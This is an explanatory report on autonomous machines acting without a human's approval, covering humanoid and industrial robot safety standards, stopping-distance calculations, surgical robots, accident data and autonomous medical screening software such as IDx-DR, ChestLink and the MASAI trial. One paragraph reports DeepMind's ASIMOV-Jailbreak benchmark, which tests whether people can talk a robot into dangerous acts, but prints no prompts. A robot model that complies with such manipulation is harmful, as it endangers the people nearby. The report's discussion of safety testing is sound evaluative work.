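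Learned models can also be slow to react. In *CLIFT* (2026), a study of how to adapt a Gemini model to a humanoid robot, the model issues 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only after the robot has carried it out. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than two and a half metres in that time. A faster program keeps the robot balanced and drives its joints, but *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such programs have no information about the robot's surroundings. The paper adds a learned layer that compares the positions of the robot, its load and nearby objects, and weighs following the commanded movement against avoiding a collision. This layer avoided collisions better than rival designs in simulation, and was also run on a real humanoid. Because it trades one aim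 against the other, it makes collisions rarer but does not rule them out.

The interlock is deliberately simple and needs no information about the robot's task. When a laser scanner detects something entering a zone, or a monitor detects the arm exceeding its speed limit, a safety controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. Engineers can calculate how often the interlock will fail. ISO 13849, the international standard for safety controls on machinery, grades these controls by "performance level". Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that runs 6,000 hours a year would take about 167 years to reach a million hours.

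Developers also train the planner to look out for people. DeepMind's reasoning model of July 2026 stops the robot when a person comes close and resumes once the area is clear, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. This would look the same to a bystander as a stop by a safety controller, but the evidence behind it is different. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature and warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

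The planner can, however, deal with dangers that a scanner cannot detect, such as a spill on the floor or a child with a pill in its mouth. DeepMind tests its models on such cases. In one test, the model receives a rule that it may lift up to 10 kg with one arm and 10 to 20 kg with two, but nothing heavier. It must then point to the objects it may lift. This written limit holds only if the model judges the weights correctly and obeys the rule, whereas a limit on motor force would hold regardless.

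In November 2026 DeepMind released another test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, of whether people can talk a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which summarises a report in Ars Technica, says the test has 1,500 prompts and gives the best system a safety rate of 98.8%, against 73.5% for its predecessor. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives 99.5% and 82%, perhaps for a different measure. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement, though at 98.8%, 18 of the 1,500 prompts would still succeed.

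### Fences, stops, distance and force

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 is for the company that makes the robot and Part 2 is for the company that installs it. The American edition adds a Part 3 for the employer who uses it, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. Maren Roush, a standards manager at the trade association A3, said the new edition has more than 30 safety functions, while the 2012 American edition had two or three (Mehta, 2025, *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*).

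The oldest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. The 2025 edition also allows boundaries made of sensors and scanners. In a *monitored standstill*, the robot holds still with its motors powered while a person is in its space, for example to load a part, and the safety controller cuts power if it moves. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot works while people are at a distance, slows as they approach and stops before they can reach it. Under *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people, but its speed and force are too low to injure them. A worker may also lead the arm by hand.

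The limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document that The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes as now merged into the main standard. ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses pressing on a spring:

highest safe speed = F ÷ √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/(mass of body part) + 1/(moving mass of robot)

F is the largest force the body part should receive and k is its stiffness. For a brief blow to the chest, the document uses an F of 280 newtons, a k of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kg. If the moving part of the arm has a mass of 10 kg, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg and the highest safe speed is 0.63 metres per second, less than half of walking pace. Robots that rely on gentle contact are therefore light or slow, and usually both.

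ANSI notes that the new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". A robot arm that moves gently becomes dangerous when someone fits it with a knife, and its maker can't control that. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the company that chooses the tool, the task and the layout.

### How far away is far enough

Speed and separation monitoring depends on one number, the distance at which the robot must begin to stop so that it is still before a person can touch it:

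S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Z

Sh is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. Sr is how far the robot travels before the brakes act, and Ss is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while it slows steadily to rest. Adding 0.10 m for C (the intrusion distance) and 0.07 m for Z (the position uncertainty) gives a required separation of 1.06 m, 60% of which comes from the person's walking.

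When the robot moves twice as fast, its brakes determine how much farther it must stay from a person. If stronger brakes can still stop it in 0.3 seconds, the distance grows by a quarter. If the braking force stays the same, the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop, its braking distance quadruples, and the person has more time to walk toward it.

| Distance in metres | Robot at 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s, still stops in 0.3 s | 2.0 m/s, same braking force |
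|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach (Sh) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| Robot before braking (Sr) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Robot while braking (Ss) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Allowances (C + Z) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Total (S) | 1.06 | 1.31 | 2.09 |

Reaction time matters just as much. If the robot moving at 1.0 metre per second relied on a model that updates its observations only every 1.6 seconds, as in *CLIFT*, the distance could reach 4.96 m, more than the width of most living rooms. Relying on a person with a stop button would not shorten it much, because they need about a second to notice a problem and press the button.

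A faster arm can work without a fence if it slows early enough. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that its MR-1 was the first high-speed, fenceless industrial arm certified to ISO 10218. The arm adjusts its speed to the objects it senses around it, up to a maximum of 10 metres per second. At that speed, with the reaction and stopping times used above, it would need 3.31 m of clear space, although its reach is only 0.9 m. In a busy workshop it would presumably run at top speed only when nobody was near. The certificate covers Part 1 of the standard, which deals with the robot itself, so a factory that buys the arm must still assess the risks of its layout and tools.

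Each stop reduces output, which is a reason to plan movements that keep the robot clear of people before the brake has to act. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit similarly argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong.

### Robots that fall when they stop

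All of these protections rely on a robot being safe at rest. An arm bolted to the floor is, but a two-legged robot stays up only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if a safety controller cuts its power. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

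The separation distance doesn't account for a robot falling over. A robot 1.7 m tall can fall on someone standing 1.7 m away, well beyond the 1.06 m in the worked example. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor releases about 700 joules as it falls, whereas 10 kg of arm moving at 1 metre per second has only 5 joules of kinetic energy. Limiting the force of a collision is also harder. If all 80 kg took part in a collision with someone's chest, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 would limit the robot's speed to about 0.34 metres per second.

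Keeping a distance has a further drawback for robots that handle things. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in 2025 that mobile warehouse robots stay safe by touching nothing, while a humanoid's whole purpose is to touch things. Wise said in Tech Briefs (2025) that "zero" humanoids could safely share a space with people, and that the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop for them.

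Engineers have several partial solutions. Neura Robotics, a German company, says that its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base with the battery low down, so that it stays upright without power. Fort Robotics combines information from sensors on the robot and around the workplace so that the robot can respond in a more measured way than stopping abruptly. The wheeled base is the most convincing of these because it makes cutting the power safe again. A controlled collapse depends on joints, battery and balance software that still work during a fault, and if the balance software is a learned program, as it is in *CLIFT*, the safeguard depends on the complex software it was meant to guard against.

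### What humanoids may do in factories

No published ISO standard fully covers robots that choose their own movements near people. An annex to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-1, compares the standard with European machinery law and marks the hazards of a machine's mobility as "Not covered". The standard can apply to a humanoid's arms but not to its walking. In its case for a new standard, BSI said that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in factories.

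The new standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It applies only in workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator alone controls, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid that someone drives by remote control all the time. In 2026 it was a committee draft, which national members comment on before a wider vote. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), Carole Franklin of A3 said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and that publication was planned for about May 2028. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, will follow.

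Until then, the law leaves factories considerable freedom. In the United States, ISO 10218 is voluntary, although employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. In Europe, the machinery rules, soon to be replaced by the EU Machinery Regulation, require makers to assess risks whether or not a specific standard exists. A company could therefore let a humanoid walk among its staff if it could justify the risk. In practice, the robots mostly work apart from people. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage. Koetsier expects humanoids to be working outside cages within 18 months of October 2026, slightly before the standard is due.

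A recent trial took place at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Parada (2026) announced the underlying model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from bins and put them in trays in the order each car needed. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that one model managed the sequence of work while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time on working production lines, and the companies call the project a proof of concept.

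The 96% figure is evidence of skill, but neither Gasgoo nor Infobae reports how many attempts it covers, how often staff stepped in, or whether people could walk up to the robot while it worked. If it refers to individual brackets, the robot got one in 25 wrong, which a factory would notice quickly. Kanishka Rao of DeepMind said that closing the last 4% would be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, said developers must choose between the highest accuracy in a few situations and the ability to do many things.

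DeepMind also reports that the new model completed tasks safely 33% more often with obstacles nearby and 43% more often with people nearby. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 43% rise could be from 50% to 72% or from 65% to 93%. According to UA.News, the model runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command. Any device that has to stop the robot within a fraction of a second should therefore be on the robot itself.

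### Robots at home

Robot vacuum cleaners already act alone in many homes. They map the rooms, choose a route, turn back at stairs and return to their dock to charge, without a person approving each step. They need no protective distance because they can do little harm. A 4 kg cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second has less than a fifth of a joule of kinetic energy, so its designers can let it bump into people's ankles.

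A humanoid that loads a dishwasher is strong and can choose from a wide range of movements, but it doesn't yet know many chores. When the robot company 1X opened orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered remote help with tasks the robot couldn't do alone. The owner could book a session in which a 1X employee watched through the robot's cameras and guided it through the task. Such a session escalates the task to a stranger who can see into the house, while the resident's role is to approve the session. Video delay also slows the operator's reactions, so the robot must still be able to stop by itself when a child runs past.

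A child running at 3 metres per second also raises the required separation in the worked example from 1.06 m to 1.62 m, and few kitchens have that much room to spare. Cass lists pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects as other difficulties, and estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from their own failures. iMerit works on training data, so Cass has an interest in this diagnosis, but The Next Web also judged in July 2026 that robots were still far from ready for the home.

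The robot safety standard ISO 13482 applies in homes, and a revision of its 12-year-old text was close to final approval in May 2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objected that the revision covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits or test methods for how robots and people affect each other. For example, a resident who steps aside for a robot changes what it detects and does next. Lee also asked whose gait and reactions would count as normal, since older people are often the intended users but have little say in the standards committees.

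The objection is fair, but the remedy is difficult because a strict limit needs a defined setting, and Lee accepts that a robot confined to standard rooms and healthy adults would be of little use in a real home. A committee could still set the greatest force a household robot may apply to a person, or how it must behave when its battery fails, without deciding what normal behaviour is. Researchers have studied such rules less than physical protection. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

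### Robots in the operating theatre

Because a surgical robot has to cut or press on the patient, hospitals rely on narrow tasks and a clinician in charge for safety, rather than on distance. Wu and colleagues describe robots that take over bounded parts of a procedure, and "virtual fixtures", software boundaries that resist when the surgeon guides an instrument towards a forbidden area. They want a robot to slow down, stop or hand back control when its confidence falls, its sensors give conflicting readings or the patient shows discomfort.

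Most surgical robots on the market decide very little. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 robots that the US regulator cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86% at the lowest level of assistance, where the surgeon controls the instruments and the robot steadies or guides the movement. Only 8% reached the third level, at which the robot can plan a task and, once the surgeon has approved the plan, carry it out with some discretion over its movements.

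Researchers have gone further in the laboratory. In 2025 a Johns Hopkins University team reported in *SRT-H* that its robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery, a main stage of gallbladder removal, on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without human intervention but more slowly than a surgeon. One learned program gave instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when a movement went wrong, and a second learned program turned them into motion. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 30%, so they show that the robot can do the task but not that it can do so reliably. In 2022 another Johns Hopkins robot had stitched bowel in live pigs, which move and bleed, but under a surgeon's supervision.

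### Accidents

Injury figures exist mainly for older kinds of robot. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching national records for keywords. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In most cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of these deaths happened during maintenance, when people have a reason to be inside the safety fence.

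Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, mainly cutting off fingers or fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly fracturing legs and feet. The reports leave out many states and all injuries that didn't lead to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay. Neither study counted the hours that people spent near robots, so neither can give an injury rate. Roush says that industrial robots have a much better safety record than other machinery, but gives no figures for the comparison.

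Reports of harm in robotic surgery provide little evidence about robots that choose their own movements. Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, counted 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries in reports to the US regulator between 2000 and 2013. However, surgeons controlled nearly all of those robots directly, and a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm.

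Humanoids have almost no safety record. In the Mint article, manufacturers said they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, though recent videos showed one dancing out of control in a restaurant and another kicking a small child during a performance in China. The manufacturers' statement is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work near people and most of their working hours so far have been inside a cage or at a distance from staff. Even if humanoids had worked a million hours beside people without a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as three per million hours, by the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet happened.

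## Software that clears or refers a case without a human reader

Some clinics let software decide who needs a specialist, with no doctor looking at the image first. The software can send a sick person home, and nobody may find out until that person's next check-up, whereas people nearby know at once when a robot hits someone.

### A score, a threshold and an action

Such a program reduces each case to a score that rises with the likelihood that something is wrong. It refers patients who score above a threshold chosen by its makers and clears the rest. An on/off thermostat also acts on a threshold, but it measures the room again within minutes and can correct itself, whereas a clinic may not photograph a cleared patient's eyes again for a year.

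*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the program refers, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the program clears. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because more people score above it, both sick and healthy. *Prevalence*, the share of the people tested who have the disease, depends on who comes to the clinic and strongly affects how many errors of each kind the program makes.

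The best place for the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_fn the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_fp the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × C_fn, and referring them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp. Referral is the better choice when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

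p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless appointment, the program should refer anyone whose probability of disease is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

The formula assumes that the score is a true probability, meaning that about five in every 100 patients who score 5% have the disease. A program tuned in a hospital where one in five patients has the disease will tend to overstate the risk in a clinic where one in 20 does. The costs are also hard to state, because a needless appointment can cost the patient a day's wages and take up the specialist's time, and there is no agreed price for lost sight.

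### The first autonomous eye exam

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but only about 60% of Americans with diabetes have a yearly eye exam, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge*. On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first product in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker, now Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

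A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One program checks their quality within seconds and, if they are inadequate, indicates whether the problem is the framing or the image itself. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils and tries again. A second program then looks for damage such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into one result. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the clinic receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months.

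According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics may use the software only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. If the company changes the software enough to significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it must apply to the FDA again. A clinic can therefore choose whom to screen within these limits, but the company has already made the most important choice, which is how to balance missing disease against referring healthy people.

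Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics in 2017 to test the software. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of each participant's retina, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and its threshold beforehand and denied IDx access to them until the data were final.

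The researchers compared the software's results with expert grades for 819 participants. The software referred 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The researchers had recruited some participants with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases, and after they adjusted for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The target for sensitivity was 85%, but the statistical test only had to rule out a figure below 75%, and the true value could plausibly be as low as 82%. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, so the move to ordinary clinics and a stricter comparison lowered sensitivity by about ten points.

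Even so, the software may do better than many human examiners. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. The software also missed mostly milder cases. It referred 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or 47 of 51 when the experts also counted swelling visible only on the scan.

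Another 33 participants, ten of whom had the disease, got no result because their photographs were never good enough. If a clinic sent such people home, the share of diseased patients it referred would fall from 87% to 83%. The FDA therefore instructs clinics to escalate these cases by retesting the patients or referring them to an eye specialist. Escalations can be far more common outside a trial. In a screening study in Thailand, a different program rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality, depending on the site.

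The software also screens for only one disease. Among the 819 participants, it cleared six with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 with deposits or thinning that can accompany macular degeneration. An eye specialist might have noticed these signs. The FDA requires a warning that patients should not rely on the result for any other disease, but a patient who hears "rescreen in 12 months" could easily think their eyes are healthy.

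### What happens to 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic uses the software to screen 1,000 people with diabetes, and 200 of them (20%) have the disease it detects. At 87.2% sensitivity, the software finds 174 and misses 26. At 90.7% specificity, it clears 726 of the other 800 and refers 74 needlessly. The mix of errors would change if only 5% of patients had the disease.

| Of 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
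|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Found and referred | 174 | 44 |
| Missed | 26 | 6 |
| Referred needlessly | 74 | 88 |
| Referred patients who have the disease | 70% | 33% |
| Cleared in total | 752 | 868 |
| Cleared patients who have the disease | 3.4% | 0.7% |

Trials of a rival product show the effect of prevalence in practice. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report sensitivity of 92% to 93% and specificity of 89% to 94% for AEYE-DS, which needs one photograph per eye. Several of them work for its maker, AEYE Health. In the largest of their three studies, specificity was 91%, but 12.3% of participants had the disease, so 40% of the patients whom the software flagged did not have it.

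Whether 26 misses in 1,000 are acceptable depends on what would happen without the software. If the clinic sent everyone to an eye specialist and 60% went, a specialist who never made a mistake would find 120 of the 200 cases, while the software finds 174. But a referral helps only if the patient follows it up. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients who received the result on the spot went to their appointment, against 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. At the higher rate, about 90 of the 174 would see a specialist. Automation's advantage here is largely speed and convenience, and much of the remaining loss of patients comes after the software has referred them.

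Specialists examine the people the software refers and so discover its false alarms, but nobody examines the people it clears. In the first column of the table, a clinic that counted only how often specialists confirmed the software's referrals would get an agreement rate of 70% and learn nothing about the 26 people it missed. To detect such misses, someone has to grade a sample of the cleared images afterwards. A random tenth of the 752 would contain two or three missed cases on average, too few to tell whether the software has become worse or the clinic has had an unlucky month. The check therefore works much better for a national programme than for one clinic.

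### Use since 2018

American clinics have been slow to adopt these exams. According to Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a search of the records of nearly five million patients with diabetes found that about 3,400 had received one by the end of 2023. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Patients who got the exam were disproportionately Black and lived mostly in the South, which suggests that the few clinics using it were reaching people who were less likely to get other forms of eye imaging.

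Cost is one obstacle to adopting these systems. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set a national rate of $45.36 per exam in 2021, and KFF Health News reported that a camera could cost up to $20,000. At that rate, a clinic needs about 440 exams to pay for a $20,000 camera, before any software fee. Stanford's clinics also needed about a year to get the system through security checks and connect it to their records.

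Vendors have since removed some of these obstacles. AEYE Health (2026) announced in January that its exam now runs inside Epic, a widely used medical records system. A nurse takes the pictures, the result appears in the patient's record within seconds, and the software alerts the ophthalmology department if it finds disease. In an Israeli diabetes clinic, an operator with one hour of training got results without eye drops for 245 of 256 patients, according to AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026). Another American company, iHealthScreen, won FDA clearance for a competing system, according to Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy*. Digital Diagnostics now serves more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and accepts liability by contract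 for the diagnosis.

The best evidence for removing the human reader comes from patients who would otherwise get no exam. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered the AI exam at their usual appointment completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed theirs.

England's national screening programme already photographs more than 80% of the people it invites, and up to three trained graders look at each case, so automation would mainly save labour. Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial programs on the same 201,438 screening visits in London. Retinal Physician reports that the programs' sensitivity for disease needing referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the false alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If used for all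 2.2 million people screened in England each year, the programs would spare graders between 572,000 and 1.7 million cases, depending on which one was chosen. Some of this variation must come from the quality of the software, and some from where each company set its threshold.

In the arrangement English researchers have studied, a human grader checks the software's positive results before anyone contacts the patient. A false alarm therefore takes a few minutes of a grader's time, whereas in an American clinic it sends the patient to a specialist. Under the cost formula, the English programme should set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. A threshold that suits one country's clinics may be wrong for another's even if the patients are alike.

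### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Most people who have a chest X-ray at a routine check-up are healthy, so radiologists spend much of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes and signs the report if it finds no abnormality and sends every other image to a radiologist. It received European certification in March 2022. The medical imaging company Sectra, which now owns Oxipit, sells the software to hospitals.

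The makers of such software set its threshold so that misses are very rare. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which sensitivity exceeded 99% but specificity was 28% to 67%. The low specificity does less harm than it would in eye screening, because a healthy person whom the software doesn't clear gets the radiologist's reading they would have had anyway.

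How far to trust a normal report again depends on prevalence. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays, about 45% of which the clinicians had called normal. In 1,000 such X-rays, software with 99% sensitivity would sign off 126 to 302 normal ones and five or six abnormal ones, so 2% to 4% of its normal reports would be wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 were abnormal, as might happen at routine check-ups, it would sign off 266 to 637 normal X-rays and on average half an abnormal one, so at most 0.2% of its normal reports would be wrong. Check-ups are therefore a sensible place to start, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers.

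Experts also disagree on what "normal" means. An old scar on an elderly patient's lung may need no action, but a program that treats every scar as abnormal will clear few elderly patients. Nash and colleagues want the profession to agree on a definition first. They also point out that a normal image doesn't always rule out the need for more tests. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows, and software that analyses only the image can't take the patient's history and symptoms into account.

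Hospitals have mostly moved cautiously. Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands first tried software that wrote complete reports, found this premature, and switched to sorting normal from abnormal, according to Oxipit's *Transforming Radiology Workflows*. *The AI Bouncer at the X-Ray Club* (2026) reports that five NHS hospitals in Britain ran a program silently for 12 months on 63,083 X-rays so that researchers could check its sorting without affecting patients. British rules on medical radiation currently prevent software from clearing X-rays on its own, because a human must sign every report.

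Nash and colleagues propose that, if Britain changes the rules, radiologists report a random sample of the images the software has called normal, since the usual comparison between two readers would no longer be possible. They also warn that radiologists who see only suspicious images may gradually lose confidence in calling one normal, and that trainees would have fewer images of healthy lungs to learn from.

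### One reader or two for a mammogram

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used software to decide how many radiologists should read each one. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas.

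*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover more than 105,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The ratio of these rates was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't show that the software prevents interval cancers. It did narrowly rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

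Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% in the MASAI trial. Replacing two readers with at least one can reduce that work by 50% at most, so MASAI came close to the limit. To reduce it further, screening programmes have to stop using a human reader for some mammograms. Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the software company Vara received European certification, covering 32 countries, to issue reports on normal screening mammograms without a radiologist's review.

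MASAI doesn't provide evidence for removing the human reader, because a radiologist looked at every image in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the software that MASAI used. Of the cancers that screening had detected, 87.1% scored 10 on the older version, the one in the trial, and 93.5% on the newer. A programme whose radiologists stopped reading images that scored below 10 could have missed about one in eight of those cancers with the older version and one in 15 with the newer. A cautious programme would set the cut-off for skipping the radiologist well below 10 and check it again after every software update, since the meaning of a score can change.

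Software can also add to the radiologists' scrutiny. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high score sent the case to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. The table shows who looks at an image in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Low score | High score | Effect on human work |
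|---|---|---|---|
| US eye screening | Nobody | Specialist examines the patient | Removes the reader |
| Eye screening as studied in England | Nobody, except for a sample | Human grader | Removes the reader from cleared cases |
| ChestLink | Nobody | Radiologist | Removes the reader from normal cases |
| MASAI | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Redirects effort |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and a discussion | Adds a check |

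Hospital managers often think the software can do more than hospitals are allowed to use it for. The head of New York City's public hospitals said in April 2026 that the hospital system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Patients are more hesitant. Nash and colleagues cite a survey by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists in which 80% supported AI in radiology and 5% supported its autonomous use.

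### Rejected parts and detected falls

A factory inspection line works the same way. A camera photographs each part, software scores it for defects, and a jet of air blows any part that scores above a threshold into a reject bin. If scrapping a good plastic clip costs €0.50 and letting a defective one reach a customer costs €50, the line should reject any clip with more than about a 1% chance of being defective. A defective brake component could kill someone, so its threshold should be far lower.

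Defects are usually rare, so false alarms make up a large share of rejected parts. Suppose one part in 1,000 is bad, and the software has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 parts, it catches 99 of the 100 bad ones and throws away 999 good ones. If a worker rechecks the rejected parts, a false alarm takes a few seconds of work instead of wasting a good part, so the factory can set a lower threshold for rejection, much as the English eye programme can for referral. A factory can also measure its misses more easily than a clinic can, by testing accepted parts to destruction.

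A home fall detector, worn on the wrist or mounted on the ceiling, responds to a sudden drop and an impact followed by stillness by calling a relative or an emergency service. A miss can leave someone on the floor for hours, while a false alarm usually leads only to a phone call or a wasted ambulance trip. The threshold for calling should therefore be low, but falls are rarer than the movements that resemble them. If a wearer falls twice a year and drops heavily into a chair or bangs the device 20 times a day, a detector with 99% specificity would raise 73 false alarms a year.

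To limit false alarms, designers often have the device sound a warning and wait before calling anyone, so that a wearer who is fine can cancel. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless a person objects. With the delay, most false alarms do little harm, and the device still calls for someone who is unconscious and can't press the button. It works less well when a wearer is conscious but confused and cancels a call they need. Wearers who tire of frequent warnings may also leave the device in a drawer.

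## Assistants that act through connected devices and accounts

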